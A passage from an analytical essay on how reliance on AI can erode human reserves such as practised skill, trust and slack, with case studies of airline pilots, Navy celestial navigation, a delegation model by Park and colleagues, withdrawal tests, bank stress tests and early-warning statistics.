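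People can also misjudge how much a tool is doing for them. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* describes a 2025 trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI. Experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI on their own large projects, but they believed it had made them faster. Coding tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown may have disappeared. The programmers' mistake is still a reason to measure how well AI replaces what is lost rather than rely on users' impressions.

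People who have lost a skill can still easily check an AI's work when the result is plain to see. A driver knows whether she has reached the right address, but a patient may not learn for years that somebody misread a scan. A second AI model could check the work, though models often make the same mistakes.

How quickly people must rebuild a reserve depends on how long they can manage without it. A city could wait a few months for new translators, but a country that had lost most of its surgeons could not manage for the decade or more it takes to train new ones.

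The elasticity formula leaves out who controls the output and who gets paid for it. Suppose a hospital pays $50,000 a year for a tool that saves it $200,000 in staff time. As long as the radiologists can work without the tool, the supplier can't charge more than $200,000. Once the radiologists lose that ability, the hospital might pay almost anything to avoid closing the department. Competition between suppliers would limit the price only if the hospital could switch. Staff also lose influence when an employer no longer needs them. A government that can run its tax office without clerks doesn't have to worry that they will refuse an unlawful order.

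### What AI can and can't supply

| Reserve | What AI can supply | What may be missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practised skill | Routine work, often of a higher standard | Someone who can catch the AI's errors |
| Shared knowledge | Explanations, and synthetic data where a computer can check the results | New observations in a public record that others can correct |
| Epistemic diversity | Ideas a person would not have thought of | Errors unrelated to everyone else's |
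| Review capacity | Sorting and first checks | An accountable person who has examined the case |
| Trust in institutions | Evidence that an institution is accurate | People's willingness to rely on it |
| Informal norms | Software that enforces limits, and agents that hold back | People's own restraint where nothing enforces it |
| Slack | Extra capacity within minutes | Capacity that still works during an AI outage |

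Slack comes closest to meeting the conditions, because when AI can finish the work alone, a second AI supplier may be as good a backup as spare staff, unless the same outage stops both suppliers. Whether practised skill meets them varies by job and depends mostly on how easily people can check the result. For shared knowledge, the last condition is the least likely to be met. An AI company could store everything its users discover and make it more useful than any public archive, but the company would decide who could see it and on what terms.

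AI models are a poor substitute for independent advisers as long as they make so many of the same errors. AI could let reviewers check much more, but if nobody accountable understands the checks, people who lose a case have no one to question about the decision.

Trust is different because it consists of people's attitudes. A machine can reduce the need for it. If software let anyone check a tax bill against the law in seconds, people wouldn't have to take the tax office's word. But they would have to trust the software, so some of their trust would shift from the tax office to whoever ran it. Voters can remove the government responsible for a tax office, but not the directors of a software company.

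Software also can't do all of the trusting for people. An assistant could read a flood warning, judge it reliable and book a hotel, but its user would still have to decide to leave home. People may come to trust AI advice enough to leave, in which case the AI would have rebuilt the reserve of trust by changing what people do rather than by acting in their place.

Machines can supply the effects of restraint more easily. A booking system that limits each party to one table keeps tables free even if every diner is selfish. But people who rely on such limits may become less considerate where there are none, just as lateness at the day-care centres stayed high after the fines ended. AI agents that showed restraint without a rule would be a better substitute, at least as long as their owners could not switch to more selfish ones.

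Trust and restraint are also valuable partly for their own sake. Solow pointed out that people want most natural resources for their uses, but he made an exception for Yosemite because people value it for itself. Someone whose neighbours leave her property alone only because a camera records them may be just as safe as someone with honest neighbours, but she has lost something she cared about.

### Pilots who still fly by hand

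Airlines have automated most of the flying but kept pilots as a backup. RASG-PA reports that pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested how much flying skill pilots of automated aircraft keep. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flying hours each, flew a simulator with and without its automatic systems. They could still read the instruments and handle the controls reasonably well, although only two ever practised with all the main aids switched off.

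The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that computers usually handle, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and noticing failed instruments. None of them practised navigating without the flight computer. When they had to do so in the simulator, they missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet on 5 of 32 occasions. Those five misses averaged nearly 4,700 feet.

Their attention may explain part of this. Pilots said they were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time on full automation, but only 7 per cent when flying by hand without aids. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. Pilots might therefore preserve some skill by closely following what the computer does. However, Casner and colleagues had no results from before the pilots used automation, so they couldn't tell how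 much skill the pilots had lost.

Aviation regulators want airlines to maintain this backup because pilots have no time to relearn anything when an autopilot disconnects. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Flightpath Management* (FAA, 2022), says pilots must be able to fly by hand at any time, even for a whole flight. It encourages airlines to let pilots practise hand flying on normal flights when conditions allow.

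The European Union Aviation Safety Agency is more cautious about manual flying practice with passengers on board, and its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) advises airlines to assess carefully when it is safe. The document also notes that some European operators require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. Neither document is binding, so how well pilots maintain manual flying as a backup depends partly on their employer.

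### The Navy's return to the stars

The US Navy's officer training programme at civilian universities stopped teaching navigation by the stars in 2000, six years before the Naval Academy did, according to Arneson's *Charting a New Course* (2015). The Navy began reinstating the training in 2011, starting with navigators on surface warships, the sailing magazine Ocean Navigator reports. The Academy resumed its lessons four years later, on instructions from the head of the Navy.

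Navigation by the stars is a good backup because it doesn't fail along with the main system. A sextant, which measures a star's height above the horizon, needs no electricity or satellites. The Navy was worried about cyberattacks, but Arneson writes that they aren't the most likely reason for a ship to lose satellite navigation. An electrical fault or a broken satellite could also cause the loss.

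The skill was also fairly easy to recover. The gap at the Academy lasted only nine years, and textbooks were still available. But the course includes just three hours on the subject, and KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015) points out that this won't make students skilled with a sextant. Some get more practice on summer training cruises. A 2017 article from the U.S. Naval Institute described a similar weakness in the Coast Guard, where most sextants were handled more often for annual inventories than for navigation. Counting sextants or classroom hours could make the reserve look healthy even if few officers could find their position with a sextant.

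### The enrichment paradox

Park and colleagues built a model in which better AI can destroy human capability. They named it after a paradox in ecology, where a richer food supply for prey can destabilize both the prey and its predators. The model has two equations, given here in the version where everyone behaves alike:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

H is human capability, from 0 to 1. D is the share of tasks people delegate to AI, and K is AI's capability on the same scale as H. In the first equation, people learn at rate α from the tasks they still do themselves and forget at rate β as they delegate more. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people start learning even with no capability left. In the second equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are (γ) and when others delegate (δ). Delegation lowers human capability, which widens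 AI's lead and causes more delegation.

In simulations of 100 people, their average capability stayed above 0.80 as long as AI capability was below 0.80. Their average fell to 0.594 when AI capability was 0.85, to 0.162 at 0.90 and to 0.045 at 0.95. The fall was steepest near an AI capability of 0.85, which Park and colleagues call the critical threshold. Changing the rates of learning and forgetting, the social pressure or the range of tasks AI could do moved this threshold between about 0.82 and 0.92.

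This range may make the threshold look more certain than it is. In the equations alone, the state of full human capability stays stable until AI capability reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute the lower threshold in the simulations to random variation, which pushes people into dependence early. The result also depends on the starting point, because the equations have two stable states when AI capability is below 1. The simulations began with human capability at about 0.8 and 10 per cent of tasks delegated. When Park and colleagues ran the equations from a human capability of 0.95 with 2 per cent of tasks delegated, human capability stayed near its maximum for every AI level below 1.

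The model also corresponds only loosely to real AI. Park and colleagues' test scores put GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023, just past the threshold, but a less generous estimate of its bar exam result would lower that to 0.83. Calculators come out as safe in the model because Park and colleagues set the range of tasks at 0.01 for calculators and 0.80 for AI, but they chose those values and didn't measure them.

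Park and colleagues based the forgetting rates on studies of students, endoscopists, drivers and pilots. For the endoscopists, they treated the whole fall in the Polish detection rate as lost skill, though its cause is disputed. For the drivers, they turned a correlation into a 30 per cent loss, but a correlation can't show how much anyone lost.

Park and colleagues also fitted the capability equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption to represent delegation. The fit was close, but the data end before ChatGPT's release and can't show whether a threshold exists. They call the threshold a hypothesis.

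Their claim that the loss is practically irreversible is weaker still. They state that capability would need about 2,000 steps to recover from zero to a half after AI is removed. But learning speeds up as capability returns, and solving their equation with their own values (α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01) gives about 92 steps, less than half the length of their simulations. Recovery would still fail if people went on delegating everything, because in the model they learn only from tasks they do themselves.

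A version of the model with two skills tests the argument that AI frees people for better work. People who handed one skill to AI and spent all the saved time on the other became slightly more capable overall, but both skills collapsed once AI could do both. This result also depends on the model's assumptions, but it shows that the argument holds only if there is valuable work that AI can't yet do.

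Required practice helped less in the simulation than the headline gain of 92 per cent suggests. With AI capability at 0.90, making people do 20 per cent of tasks without AI raised their own capability only from 0.159 to 0.305. Making them do 40 per cent raised it to just above 0.5. The FAA advises airlines against quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them, and a simulation like this one doesn't provide that evidence. Airlines could start to collect it by randomly assigning pilots different amounts of manual practice and testing them a year later in situations they hadn't rehearsed.

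## Testing for a loss that normal performance hides

Ordinary flights reveal little about how well pilots can fly by hand, because the autopilot does most of the flying. AI can hide a loss of skill in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that radiologists working alone catch 80 per cent of tumours, an AI tool catches 90 per cent, and its misses are unrelated to theirs. Together they catch 98 per cent. If the radiologists' own rate halves to 40 per cent, the combined rate drops only to 94 per cent, so just a tenth of the loss shows up. If the supplier also improves the tool from 90 to 97 per cent, the combined rate is 98.2 per cent, and the hospital's results are slightly better than before the radiologists lost skill.

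An organization can test for a hidden loss by taking the AI tool away for a while, simulating an emergency, or looking for statistical signs that a reserve is recovering more slowly from small shocks.

### Taking the tool away

A withdrawal test should start with a record of how well people perform before they get the tool, because a later gap between aided and unaided work may only show that the tool is good. Once the tool is in use, a hospital, for example, should pick days or cases at random for unaided work, because doctors might otherwise switch the tool off only for easy patients. It should announce the choice at the last moment so that nobody can postpone difficult cases. Longer withdrawals can also help separate lost skill from a habit of relying on the tool. If unaided results return to the level recorded before the tool within a week, habit is the more likely explanation.

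Something else may have changed since the baseline. *Augmentation or erosion* lists seasonal variation as one possible reason Polish endoscopists found fewer adenomas after their clinics adopted an AI detector. Clinics that haven't yet adopted the tool can provide a comparison. If unaided detection fell by six percentage points at clinics with the tool and by four elsewhere, the tool would probably account for about two points of the decline.

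A standard formula gives the number of cases needed in each period:

n = 7.85 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))/(p − q)²

Here p is the detection rate before the tool and q is the unaided rate afterwards. The figure of 7.85 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change and the usual 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed.

A hospital needs about 820 unaided examinations per period to detect a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, the size of the Polish one, and about 7,800 to detect a fall to 26.4 per cent. At 100 unaided examinations a month, the larger fall would take about eight months to detect and the smaller one six and a half years. Very long records from before the tool's arrival can roughly halve the number of new examinations needed. Adding comparison clinics doubles the number each group of clinics needs in each period.

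The formula treats every case as independent, but doctors differ in how much they change. Among the experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial, individual changes ranged from a fall of 7.6 points to a rise of 13.4, though some of that spread was chance. If doctors' true changes had a standard deviation of 5 points, a study would need about 50 doctors to detect an average fall of 2 points, however many patients each one examined.

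A test that finds no significant fall may therefore have been too small. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group to detect a rise from 30 to 35 per cent, but the formula gives about 1,370. They later enlarged the trial, and the experienced doctors did more than 1,000 colonoscopies in each phase, but their result is still compatible with a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent.

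People may also refuse to give up the tool. METR (2026) paid 57 programmers to let it decide at random which of their tasks they could do with AI. Some of the programmers it approached declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those it surveyed, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR concluded that the missing people and tasks probably led it to underestimate how much AI speeds people up. A withdrawal test could similarly underestimate lost skill, since the people who had lost the most would have the most reason to decline. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants don't choose.

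### The ethics of withholding a useful tool

If a tool raises detection by 3 percentage points, doctors who examine 820 patients without it will miss growths they would have found with it in about 25 people. With 7,800 patients, the number is about 230. A hospital might accept 25 missed cases to learn whether its doctors have lost a fifth of their detection rate, but 230 are harder to justify to detect a much smaller loss.

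The case for testing is stronger when the tool's benefit is uncertain. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, nobody has yet shown that finding more small growths with AI reduces deaths from bowel cancer. The review also cites a 39 per cent increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which may expose patients to unnecessary procedures. Some patients might therefore be better off without the tool.

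When a tool clearly saves lives, hospitals can test clinicians without it in ways that put no patient at risk. Radiologists can read stored scans whose diagnoses are already known, or record their own answer before they see the tool's. Surgeons can work on models. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* describes a course in stitching kidney wounds with a surgical robot, in which AI showed some participants the path an expert would take. Those participants still did better than a control group in three sessions without the guidance, so there was no sign that they had come to depend on it.

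These substitutes are less realistic because a radiologist may concentrate harder than usual when she knows she is taking a test, and less when she knows the tool will check her answer.

### Staging the emergency

A withdrawal test measures individual performance, but an organization also has to cope when several things go wrong at once. Failover drills test that ability directly. A stress test estimates what a shock would do without causing one, so it can cover disasters that nobody would stage.

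Bank stress tests are the best-known example. In early 2009, American regulators estimated how the 19 largest banks would fare in a deeper recession, and found that ten of them together needed about $75 billion more capital. The banks' accounts could not have shown this, because they mostly recorded losses that had already happened. The Federal Reserve now uses regular stress tests to set each large bank's stress capital buffer, the extra capital it must hold to absorb losses.

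A poor test can be falsely reassuring. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant American mortgage companies, published its stress-test model in 2001 and then hardly updated it. Both companies still passed the test in early 2008, and the government had to take them over that September.

In October 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed to publish its stress test models and scenarios every year and invite public comment. Volkova reports in *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued that the tests had too little transparency, varied unreasonably from year to year and gave banks no meaningful way to appeal. A bank that has to hold billions more in capital because of a calculation it can't inspect has a reasonable complaint.

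Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, opposed the plan in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025). He predicted that banks would buy assets whose risks the published models underestimated, and would use temporary hedges they couldn't maintain in a real crisis. He also expected banks to keep less capital above the minimum and invest less in their own risk management once they could predict their results. That could leave the whole system relying on the Federal Reserve's models and exposed to whatever those models missed.

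These are an opponent's predictions, and Barr complained that nobody had estimated how much the gaming would reduce capital. He also feared that public comment would slow the tests, and that fear soon had some support. According to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, the Federal Reserve kept the existing buffers through 2027 so that it could revise its models in response to comments. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* because the 2026 test would normally have updated the buffers to reflect the banks' current risks.

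A hospital that announced its emergency scenario a year ahead could have similar trouble, because wards might cut any spare staff or equipment that the scenario didn't require.

### Statistical warnings of a tipping point

Drills and withdrawal tests interrupt normal work. A less disruptive method would be to look for warnings in figures that an organization already collects. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, proposed that many different systems might show similar signs before they reach a tipping point. As a system gets closer, it recovers more slowly from small shocks. Each year's level therefore resembles the previous year's more closely, and the effects of shocks accumulate, so the variance rises.

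Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, give the relationship for a simple system:

correlation between successive measurements = e^(−recovery rate × time between them)

In the earlier fishery model, the recovery rate near the upper steady stock R is r(2R/K − 1). With no fishing, the stock is 100 and the recovery rate is 0.1 a year, which gives a correlation of about 0.90 between one year's stock and the next. At a take of 2.4, close to the limit of 2.5, the stock is 60, the rate falls to 0.02, and the correlation rises to 0.98. The stock would then take about 35 years to recover half of a small loss, compared with about seven without fishing. If the random shocks stayed the same size, the variance of the stock would eventually be five times as high as without fishing.

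Thirty annual observations couldn't reliably distinguish the two stocks. An estimate from a record that short typically misses by about 0.1, more than the 0.08 gap between them, and it tends to be too low. Monthly measurements would hardly help, because the length of the record matters much more than the number of observations. By a rough calculation, telling the stocks apart would take well over a century of records.

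A reserve without a tipping point may decline without this warning. In the radiology example without feedback, ability loses a tenth of its level each year no matter how much the doctors practise, so its recovery rate is always 0.1. Ability could therefore fall from 100 to 50 while the yearly correlation stayed at 0.90.

Du Plessis and colleagues explain that the method also requires the pressure on the system to change slowly and in a consistent direction, and random shocks to be too small to tip the system by themselves. A company that gives its whole staff an AI tool in one week does not meet the requirement for slow change.

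The method has worked on a real ecosystem. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment in which researchers gradually added predators to a lake over three years to destabilize its food web, while monitoring a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

Records of past collapses are weaker evidence. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) points out that a run of bad luck can tip a stable system and also raise its variance and correlation beforehand. Researchers who study only systems that collapsed may mistake these increases for a useful warning. The signs can also appear in systems that never shift suddenly, and Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify whole classes of such systems that always show them.

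*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested the signals on plankton records from nine lakes and found that most did no better than chance. With yearly data, the traditional method was right about 29 per cent of the time. The best method, which combined several kinds of plankton, was right about 71 per cent of the time, but its margin of error included 50 per cent.

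Tracking the level of a reserve may work better than tracking its fluctuations. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, examined temperatures in ten beehives, five of which collapsed. They scored each indicator on how well it separated the hives that collapsed from the rest, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the most detailed records, variance scored 0.53 and correlation 0.38, while a fall in average temperature scored 0.66. Ten hives are too few to establish a ranking. Temperature was also only a rough guide to a colony's strength, and the team recommends measuring strength directly where possible.

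Warning signs in people can be real but ambiguous. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) looked for such signs in students' mathematics practice scores. It notes that the signs show weakening stability but not the direction of the coming change, so they could precede a breakthrough as well as a collapse.

A more sensitive warning test misses fewer collapses but gives more false alarms. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured this trade-off with 40 observations of a simulated population under growing pressure. When they limited false alarms to 5 per cent of stable populations, a test based on rising variance detected only 25 per cent of collapses. When they required the test to detect 90 per cent of collapses, it gave false alarms for 49 per cent of stable populations.

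Suppose 50 out of 1,000 hospitals are close to a tipping point, and the alarm works as well as it did in that simulation. The stricter setting would catch about 12 of the 50 and raise about 48 false alarms. The more sensitive setting would catch 45 but raise about 466 false alarms. That many false alarms could be acceptable if each led only to a short test on stored scans, but not if it made a hospital stop using AI.

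### When the measure becomes a target

Direct measures of a reserve can also become proxies. If a hospital's budget depended on its withdrawal tests, departments could schedule their best radiologists for test days and practise only the kinds of scan that usually appeared on the tests. Scores would rise while the departments' untested skills declined.

Hidden or rotating tests make this harder. Suppose radiologists need to recognize 50 conditions and each test covers five. If everyone knows which five, a department can do well by practising a tenth of the job. If examiners draw the five at random on the day, that department will on average have prepared for only a tenth of the test. To avoid the unfairness that Bowman complained about, examiners could publish the full list of conditions and the marking rules, and release each test after using it. Departments could then challenge a bad question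 without seeing the next test.

Using several measures helps if the same trick won't improve all of them. A hospital could compare its test scores with its performance in real outages, and investigate if the scores rose while the performance got worse. But each extra measure costs money, and managers can still neglect anything the measures don't cover.

Outside testers have less reason to want a good result, unless the organization they are testing chooses and pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies were paid by the firms selling mortgage securities, and they gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Outside testers also need the skill they are testing, so a profession that loses it may run short of people who can judge the loss.

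The best approach is probably for outsiders to run random tests, with little money depending on the scores. Fines for poor results would encourage cheating. Extra practice time is a better response, although a department that wanted more staff might then do badly on purpose.

The table compares the most direct measure of each reserve. Its ratings are rough judgements. "Delay" means how long the measure would take to reveal a substantial loss.

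| Reserve | Best direct measure | Delay | Cost | Ease of gaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practised skill | Unaided performance on randomly chosen days or cases, compared with a baseline from before AI | Months for a large loss, years for a small one | High if patients go without a useful tool, moderate with stored cases | Moderate, because departments can rehearse or choose who works on test days |
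| Shared knowledge | Share of recently solved problems whose solutions people can find in public sources without AI | About a year | Moderate, because experts have to supply the problems | Hard if the experts choose the problems afterwards |
| Epistemic diversity | Accuracy of individuals and of the majority, and correlation of their errors, on answers recorded before people see the AI's | Months, or however long it takes to learn the right answers | Low where people already record their judgements | Moderate, because people can consult AI secretly first |
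| Review capacity | Errors that a second reviewer finds in randomly chosen cases with no time limit | Weeks to months | Moderate, because it uses up some of the capacity it measures | Hard if the first reviewer doesn't know which cases will get a second check |
| Trust in institutions | How often people challenge decisions that independent examiners judge correct | About a year | Moderate | Easy, because an office can make challenges more difficult |
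| Informal norms | How often people take permitted but unwelcome actions when they would gain from them | Weeks to months | Low where records exist | Moderate, because people can use several accounts |
| Slack | Time to switch to the backup in an unannounced drill, and how much work the organization can then handle | Days after a drill, but up to a year if drills are annual | High, because drills disrupt normal work | Hard if the drill is a real surprise, easy if staff know the date |
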